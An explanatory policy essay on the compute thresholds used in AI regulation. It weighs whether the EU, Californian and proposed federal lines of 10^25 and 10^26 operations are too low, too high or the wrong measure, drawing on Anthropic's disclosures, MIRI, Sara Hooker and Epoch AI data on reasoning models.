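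An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft bill "represents the proposals" in this framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the draft keeps both conditions, Sacks's prediction is wrong about startups. He would have a better case if the draft instead followed SB 53, with lighter duties for every developer above the line and heavier ones only for large developers.

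The framework could still cover some companies unexpectedly, because its scope clause does not make clear whether a company that adapts an existing model must count the compute used to train the original. If it must, a big software firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model could be covered once its AI revenue passes $500 million. Silicon Valley may have quite a few such firms by 2030. Sacks's argument, however, is about small businesses rather than large firms like these.

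The harm done by covering a harmless model also depends on how burdensome coverage is. Under the draft, registered evaluators would periodically examine a developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. He cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), who expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would be bad for safety, but they would also make it inexpensive for a developer to have a harmless model covered, so it is hard to argue both that the audits will be worthless and that they will crush small developers.

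Hashim's other criticism gives Sacks more support. The framework promised to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, but Hashim calls the draft "remarkably rigid" and says it gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the compute line were equally hard to change, it would fall further below the largest models, and only the revenue and spending test would limit coverage.

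*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that uses the higher line. Any developer, whatever its size, that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. The top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, contains roughly five companies. A small firm that trained a model above 10^26 would therefore have duties under the FRONTIER Act but none under Anthropic's framework, even though the framework's compute line is ten times lower. The EU's line has no size test, so Sacks's objection fits it better than the bill he was attacking.

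LawAI made a more careful version of the complaint to California's working group in 2025. It expected governments to eventually become confident that certain models above a line no longer merit special attention, and to want to exempt them. It also warned that a single line could catch harmless models while missing dangerous ones. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes that more likely, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs without making the older models at 10^25 any more dangerous. If the Commission raised the EU line to exempt the models of 2023 and 2024, it would also exempt any new and much more capable model trained with the same compute.

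## The view that the lines were too high and missed dangerous models

The main evidence that 10^26 was too high is Sam McCandlish's statement on X on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less compute than that to train, and many took considerably less. According to IT之家, he also said that a rule relying on 10^26 alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the law's scope.

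Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article published the same day. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its research. That is a prediction, but McCandlish's statement is about models that people already use, so critics of the US line can cite a developer's own statement that frontier models have fallen below it.

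According to backslashN, the compute totals include reinforcement learning, as California's count does, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold simply by leaving that training out.

But McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" could mean six in ten or nine in ten, and a model below 10^26 could have used half of that or a tenth. He also didn't explain how the compute was counted. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The EU's count includes private synthetic data, which California's definition doesn't mention. If Anthropic left synthetic data out, some of its models could be below 10^26 by one method and above it by the other.

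Anthropic has something to gain from the statement. It has lobbied for a lower line since June, and claiming to train more efficiently than its rivals is useful to a company planning to sell shares to the public. But developers normally keep these figures secret, and McCandlish expects a lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This makes the claim more believable, though the added burden would be limited because the EU already imposes duties from 10^25 that require Anthropic to do much of the work.

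### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic made its proposal on 10 June 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026). The proposal's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and applies only to developers that also pass the revenue or spending test. Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws without passing a rigorous federal law, so California's 10^26 threshold would stay in force until then.

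Besides lowering the threshold, Anthropic wants to change which models developers report on. SB 53 requires a report at release only for models above 10^26, so a smaller Claude model doesn't need one. Anthropic wants covered developers to publish a risk report every six months on biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research. The report would cover all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally, so a developer with one model above 10^25 would have to report on its smaller models too. The exact threshold would therefore matter less for large companies.

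Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

After Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the bill.

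### A ceiling at 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely, and has drafted an example international agreement to do so. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends a line of 10^24 FLOP, ten times lower than Anthropic's. The agreement would prohibit training runs above that line, rather than just require paperwork for them, and would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it, get approval before starting, and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

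MIRI's main argument is that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws don't answer this, because there is no dependable way to infer how dangerous a model is from its prediction error. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

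MIRI therefore set its ceiling well below the training compute of the largest models. A training run at the ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 by MIRI's figures, would have exceeded it. MIRI also expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and by then the same compute will produce a more capable model.

A ceiling this low is hard to enforce. MIRI calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, and concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters that small. A 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice.

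None of this is direct evidence that the US line missed dangerous models. MIRI wrote that it did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the sense it had in mind, and it wanted a wide margin below them. A government that only wants companies to send in reports can accept more risk of misplacing the line, and has no particular reason to choose 10^24. MIRI's point about the falling compute requirement still applies to the US line, because it applies to any fixed line.

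### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide this figure by r every year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

MIRI cites Ho and colleagues (2024) for an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in late 2026, which is below even the EU line of 10^25.

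By the same calculation, a model trained in late 2026 with just under the US line of 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 operations using 2023 methods. By leaving the line unchanged, lawmakers have in effect raised it 27-fold.

The threefold rate describes pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and MIRI believes that progress has since become much faster. Another measure tracks the smallest training run that has reached a given benchmark score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it gives a higher rate, roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because it includes gains from training after pretraining. The uncertainty is enormous, and a reasonable range for a single year might be 2-fold to 200-fold.

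| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 in late 2023 takes, in late 2026 | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row can't be right. A single A100 chip at full speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under three weeks, and nobody can match a giant 2023 model with that little training. The fast rates come from short periods and vary a lot with the choice of models and scores. Some newer models also do well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind or on a stronger model's outputs. Others use more compute on each answer, which the training total doesn't include.

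The smallest figures are doubtful for another reason. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. With such methods, each further cut in the compute requirement is harder than the last. The formula doesn't account for this, so it probably exaggerates the drift at very small scales. It should be more reliable between 10^25 and 10^26, where the legal thresholds are.

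Nobody has settled the rate for 2026 either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than it did between 2022 and 2025. Measured capability hasn't accelerated nearly as much. Both larger training runs and better methods reduce loss, so METR's estimate can't be used as a value for r.

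Even the slow rate of 3-fold a year is a problem for both the 10^26 threshold and Anthropic's alternative of 10^25. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^26 operations of training compute in October 2023 needed only 10^25 by about December 2025, six months before Anthropic proposed its threshold.

All of this assumes that 10^26 was the right starting point, but the drafters had no model of that size to examine. If a dangerous model would have needed 10^27 with 2023 methods, it would need 3.7 × 10^25 in late 2026, which is above the EU line and below the US one. On that assumption, the EU's choice looks good for now. Regulators can use the drift calculation to work out how quickly a line goes out of date, but they need tests of actual models to know where to set it.

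### The first model above 10^26

Grok-3, the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. No model released in the nearly fifteen months that the order applied is known to have crossed its threshold, but companies keep their compute totals secret, so one may have.

The order also covered models that companies were still building. Training at this scale takes weeks and preparing a release takes longer, so xAI had almost certainly started work on Grok-3 before the revocation. The duty to report may therefore have applied to Grok-3 for a while, and judging the order only by released models would be unfair.

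After the revocation, no US law required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As far as anyone knows, no released model reached that threshold in 2024, and by 2026 better methods let developers compete at the frontier with less compute than that.

### Whether the strongest models still cross the line

Defenders of the 10^26 threshold can reply that only the most capable models need to cross it. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. A new model of the same strength would then still take 10^26, and a stronger one would take more. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, will use about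 1.5 × 10^27.

These are guesses, and Nesov's earlier one didn't hold up well. He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, and after the disclosure he reworked his figures on the assumption that the true number was a quarter of that. His general point is more convincing than his numbers. A developer with plenty of chips can use a better method to train the same model with less compute or a stronger model with the same compute, and companies competing at the frontier will often choose the stronger model.

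The reply can't account for the whole disclosure, because McCandlish said that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. His statement establishes that the line missed capable models. But a model can advance the frontier without being dangerous, and showing that any of them met one of the four indicators of danger would require knowing which models they were.

SB 53's wording somewhat supports the thresholds' defenders. Under the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one model above 10^26. If Anthropic has ever done that, its revenue also makes it a large frontier developer, and it has to publish and follow a safety framework however small its other models are. The law would then have identified the right company even though many of its models fall below the threshold.

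Kaplan's prediction is a bigger problem for this defence. A new company that reached the frontier without ever training above 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier developer, so it would have no obligations under California's law.

A similar difficulty affects international agreements. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, inspectors have to watch more clusters, including smaller ones that are easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

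### What a lower line would cost

A lower threshold covers more harmless models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns. By Kumar and Manning's figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have added 28 models in April 2025, and their median forecasts for the two thresholds differ by 84 models at the end of 2028.

Anthropic's company test would keep most of the cost away from small firms. But exempting them becomes riskier as dangerous models take less compute to train, which is also why a lower line is needed. When a dangerous model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to train, nearly every developer that can afford one will be covered by the revenue or spending test. If the price drops to a few million, a company with $50 million in revenue could train a dangerous model and have no duties.

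Whether regulators should raise or lower the line depends on its purpose. If it is meant to spot new dangers in the largest models, they should raise it as training runs grow. If it is meant to catch models with a known dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, they should lower it, because such models remain dangerous after stronger ones appear and take less compute to train each year. At the threefold rate, the line would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep catching them. Defenders of 10^26 tend to have the first purpose in mind and its critics the second, which explains much of their disagreement.

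Changing the threshold in only one state would add to the differences between state laws. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that developers will have to follow different rules in every state, and suggests SB 53 as a common template. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for instance, covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of compute.

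When California's Department of Technology reviews the threshold, it must follow any definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, so if Congress adopted 10^25, California might well lower its threshold too. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The first consideration favours keeping a compute threshold, perhaps a lower one. The second is harder to satisfy after McCandlish's disclosure.

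## The view that training compute was the wrong thing to measure

Some critics think no training-compute threshold could pick out the dangerous models, because the number of operations used to train a model reveals too little about it. People who want the threshold raised or lowered, by contrast, agree that some number would work.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. Her case has three main premises:

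1. The relation between compute and performance is uncertain and keeps changing.
2. Better data, later training and better design let smaller models beat larger ones.
3. Risk depends on how people use a model and what other software they connect it to.

She concludes that a fixed line will misjudge models in both directions, and that neither government justified the number it chose.

### Hooker's evidence in 2024

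Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, beat BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Over about two years, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent.

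These comparisons use model size, but the laws count compute, and developers can train a small model on far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon is more than 22 times as large but took only about five times as much compute. Llama-3 8B also took nearly nine times as much compute as Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 7B had a year earlier, so part of the rise in small models' scores came from extra compute.

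The Falcon result still supports Hooker's argument, since the model trained with less compute performed better. But both models are below the EU threshold, so the example doesn't show a model below a legal threshold outperforming one above it.

Her biological example bears more directly on the law. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times as much training compute as the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, with no obvious increase in risk over earlier ones. Hooker also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set. The model might have the same biological abilities but would be subject to the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

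Hooker doubts that anyone could have calculated the right threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but regulators need to know when a particular ability will appear. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Later research mostly supports her. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that these laws don't reliably predict how well a model will do the things people actually ask of it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes predictable performance at large scale as a promise that "proved difficult to keep".

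Poor forecasting is a serious problem for anyone choosing a compute threshold, but it is less serious for those who defend thresholds as a first filter, because their argument only requires that dangerous abilities appear first in models above the threshold.

### Predicting capability and predicting harm

Critics often conflate the claim that compute predicts capability badly with the claim that capability predicts harm badly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, puts them under separate headings.

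What regulators should do depends on whether compute is a poor predictor of capability or capability is a poor predictor of harm. Suppose compute has a correlation of 0.3 with capability, capability has a correlation of 0.9 with harm, and nothing else connects compute to harm. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.27, and testing capabilities directly could raise it to as much as 0.9. If the two figures are swapped, the correlation between compute and harm is still 0.27, but even perfect capability tests would only reach 0.3, so regulators would have to look at how people use models instead.

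Hooker and Cohere make both claims. To support the claim about harm, Cohere points to harmful training data, safety training and the setting in which a model is used. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere compares using a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

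The hospital example is convincing for harm caused by mistakes, but the compute thresholds were aimed mainly at catastrophes. Someone who wants help making a weapon will choose where to use the model, and can remove the safety training from a downloaded one. The EU's AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, as Cohere acknowledges.

Hooker's better argument about catastrophic risk is that connecting a model to search tools, other models or sensitive biological data can make it more dangerous without changing its training compute. Capability tests could detect the added danger only if the testers gave the model the same tools and data.

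### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computations or on a system's "actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

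Besides objecting to compute as a guide to capability, he complained that the bill ignored how a system was used. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, and addressing his two complaints would have required opposite changes to the bill, broadening it to cover small models and narrowing it to exempt the basic functions of large ones. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a press release from his office that the governor had faulted it both for doing too little and for doing too much.

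A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law requires much less of developers, so he may have decided that a crude measure was good enough to trigger reports and published plans. Heim and Koessler recommended something close to this. His signing of SB 53 also suggests that in 2024 he objected at least as much to the earlier bill's duties as to how it selected models.

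### Ball and Achiam on the alternatives

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in spring 2024 that developers' own incentives would weaken the thresholds. His article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts them with American banking rules that apply to banks above a certain size. Those rules have problems too, but banks generally want to grow, whereas every AI developer would like to get the same model with less compute because compute costs money. A legal threshold gives developers another reason to use less.

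Ball sees pressure to economise on compute at both ends of the industry. Startups, universities and Chinese companies facing American export controls can't get enough chips. For the largest companies, even a small percentage saved on an enormous bill is worth millions of dollars. His example is a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. This again compares size, and the figure for GPT-4's size was an outside estimate.

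He concluded that regulators would have two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only the largest companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, while smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities with too little compute to be covered. If they left it at 10^26, cheaper computing would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight.

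Ball's argument is about capability and does not depend on the claim about harm. The first half has held up well, since Anthropic now says most of its 2026 Claude models are below 10^26. The second half hasn't come true at that threshold, which few models are known to have reached. The two pressures he described partly cancel out, because cheaper chips lead developers to use more compute while better methods let them use less.

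Instead of thresholds that trigger regulation, Hyperdimensional recommends updating existing law and developing voluntary technical standards and shared methods for attacking models to find their weaknesses. Ball would still allow reporting requirements at the largest scale. This puts him closer to the filter view than his title suggests, because Executive Order 14110 mostly required reports.

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher known for his work at OpenAI, made the related criticism that safety advocates had pursued FLOP rules instead of technical standards for release. His point is about wasted effort, so it could be right even if compute predicts danger fairly well.

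A threshold determines, possibly before training, which developers must test their models, while a release standard determines which results are good enough for release. Lawmakers could have adopted both, so Achiam's criticism is fair only if work on thresholds displaced work on standards, which is hard to prove. He is right that a threshold is of limited use without a standard. Even if a company above 10^26 reports its test results faithfully, the government has no agreed basis for calling them unacceptable. Hashim points to the same gap in criticizing Anthropic's draft federal bill.

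### How well compute has predicted capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best test of the claim about capability. The paper uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. It estimates how much of the variation in scores came from compute, general progress over time, the developer's own methods and the individual model.

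Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in performance across all the models, but it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The top models' compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed every other influence.

The 32 percent figure probably understates compute's influence on models trained separately. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and the researchers usually gave each version its base model's compute, so compute can't explain differences between those versions. The frontier figure comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues still found that scale was the main driver of frontier gains when they repeated the analysis without the doubtful outside estimates.

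The variation between individual models is the most troubling result for anyone setting a legal threshold. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP would score about as well as an inefficient one trained with 4.1 × 10^26, yet the US threshold is only ten times the EU one. However, most of the models were trained with far less compute than this, and the largest ones may vary less.

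Below the frontier, the least compute used by any model that reached a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. So the critics are right about models in general, but they were mostly wrong about which models would be the strongest, at least until early 2025. The study leaves out reasoning models because its data don't cover the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten available made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

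### How Hooker's predictions turned out

Hooker expected capable models to fall below fixed thresholds as smaller models improved. McCandlish's statement that some Claude models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier supports her prediction, although he didn't identify any of them as dangerous. She also warned that the initial thresholds would be hard to change, and neither has changed since.

Her complaint that the rules left FLOP poorly defined is now partly out of date, because the Commission's guidelines and SB 53 specify which stages of training count. But lawmakers did not act on her warning about compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, finds that none of them imposes any duty tied to inference.

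Hooker expected the AI Act to affect "only a handful" of models when it took effect. The number is unlikely to stay that low, since Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Hooker also thought the next big gain in efficiency would probably require an entirely different architecture (the basic design of the neural network), but large gains have come without one. In a 2026 conference talk, *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, she still described the limits of the "current architecture".

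In the same talk, she accepted that frontier models remain large but predicted that leading developers would not make their pretrained models another four times bigger without a new architecture. It is too early to judge that forecast. She has a financial interest in it through her startup, Adaption Labs, which *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a bet against ever-larger models.

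Hooker's remedy also has problems. She would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. This would keep the rule up to date, much as the EU's poverty line, set at 60 percent of median income, moves as wages rise. But someone would have to score every model to find the top ones. Developers could also enlarge the regulated group by releasing thousands of trivial variants, since 5 percent of a longer list is more models. And a relative cutoff selects the same share whether all of the year's models are harmless or half of them are dangerous.

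### Three questions about newer methods

Much of the disagreement is now about how newer methods have affected the link between compute and capability. The EU and California count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, so the question is whether it adds so much ability per operation that two models with equal totals can differ greatly in danger.

Inference-time compute may replace some training compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. If dangerous abilities work this way, a user could make a model far below both thresholds dangerous by paying for more inference compute.

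Through distillation, a small model may inherit dangerous abilities from a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that distillation separates what a deployed model can do from the original training run. But an audience member at Hooker's talk pointed out that small frontier models often depend on expensive teacher models. A threshold may therefore cover the teacher but not the student. How much that matters depends on how many of the teacher's dangerous abilities the student acquires and how soon.

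## Whether reinforcement learning weakened the link between compute and capability

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and most of its main rivals had their own within about six months. The companies used reinforcement learning to make their existing models much better at maths, science and programming, apparently with little extra compute.

### How a reasoning model learns

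A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. OpenAI keeps its exact recipe secret, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes it as some combination of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. The reinforcement learning is a loop:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer software can check, such as a maths question or a program that has to pass certain tests.
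2. The model writes many separate attempts, often thousands of tokens long. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program scores the attempts. If software can't check the answer, a second model, called a reward model, does the scoring.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The adjusted model then moves on to new problems.

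Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a common version of reinforcement learning, training makes each right attempt much more likely, because it scored 0.75 above average, and each wrong attempt slightly less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though writing the attempts used just as much compute.

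Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, as in pretraining. The compute for the loop, leaving out the scoring, is therefore roughly

C ≈ (2 × P × G) + (6 × P × L)

where P is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, G is the number of tokens it writes and L is the number it learns from. If it learns from everything it writes, the writing accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer throws away three-quarters of the attempts because the problems were too easy or too hard, the writing accounts for 57 percent.

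A company could easily leave out the compute a model uses to write attempts during reinforcement learning. The usual pretraining formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, covers only the tokens a model learns from. Models also write attempts in the same way they answer customers, so this work may run on separate chips with the same software used to serve customers, and be recorded as inference. The Commission's guidelines should cover this compute, but California's law doesn't specify whether writing the attempts is part of reinforcement learning.

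Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI points out that developers may generate millions of responses to build a reward model, and that regulators' compute counts leave these responses out. OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". For Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot had models write whole practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

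### The gains from o1

Pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI illustrates the change since then mainly by comparing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions written by specialists) | 48% | 77% |
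| MATH Level 5 (the hardest tier of a set of competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It argues that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

That guess depends on whether o1 was built from GPT-4o and how much compute the extra training took, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. Some of the gain also comes from inference-time compute, because o1-high writes far more before it answers, and these scores can't separate that effect from the effect of the extra training.

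### Faster progress after reasoning models

A model that already scores 95 percent on a test has little room to improve, so single tests are a poor way to follow progress over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, without any assumption about training compute, so using the scale to study compute isn't circular.

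Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so the timing doesn't match perfectly. It estimated gains of about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. Fitted breakpoints are imprecise, but something besides reasoning models may have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and concluded that reasoning models seemed to drive it. It also warned that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning at about the same time.

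The three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, in which models get five tries at writing working code without outside tools, did not speed up, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning may have weakened compute as a guide to hacking ability more than as a guide to biological risk, both of which legislators had in mind. Hacking suits this kind of training well because a program can check whether an attack on a computer system worked, but not whether advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory. Still, better general reasoning probably helps with both hacking and biology.

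### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models are the best public example because the company disclosed the numbers needed to estimate their compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US threshold. DeepSeek then built two reasoning models from V3's pretrained base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and it added some fine-tuning for R1, which was released in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 rounds of training.

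Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because DeepSeek later reported about 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, or 5 percent of the roughly 2.8 million for V3. The share of operations may be smaller still, since chips tend to run well below their top speed while the model generates attempts. R1's total, including V3's pretraining, is therefore somewhere between 3.5 and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. No plausible estimate brings it near 10^25 FLOP, which would have required reinforcement learning to take twice as much compute as pretraining.

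On the index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Meta's Llama 3.1 family gives a rough idea of how much more training compute a 6.6-point gain would have taken through larger models alone, because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score in Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 7 × 10^23 | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 6.5 × 10^24 | 125.5 |
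| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 to 3.9 × 10^24 | 139.7 |

Each doubling of compute added about 2.4 points across the whole Llama family, but only 1.4 points between the two largest models. At those rates, V3 would have needed 7 to 28 times as much compute to match R1 without reasoning training, or roughly 2 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. By this crude measure, R1 performs like a model above the EU threshold, although its training compute was well below it.

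The scores have margins of error of several points, and some of R1's advantage comes from its longer answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on the outputs of an early R1-type model, so V3's score may have benefited somewhat from reasoning training.

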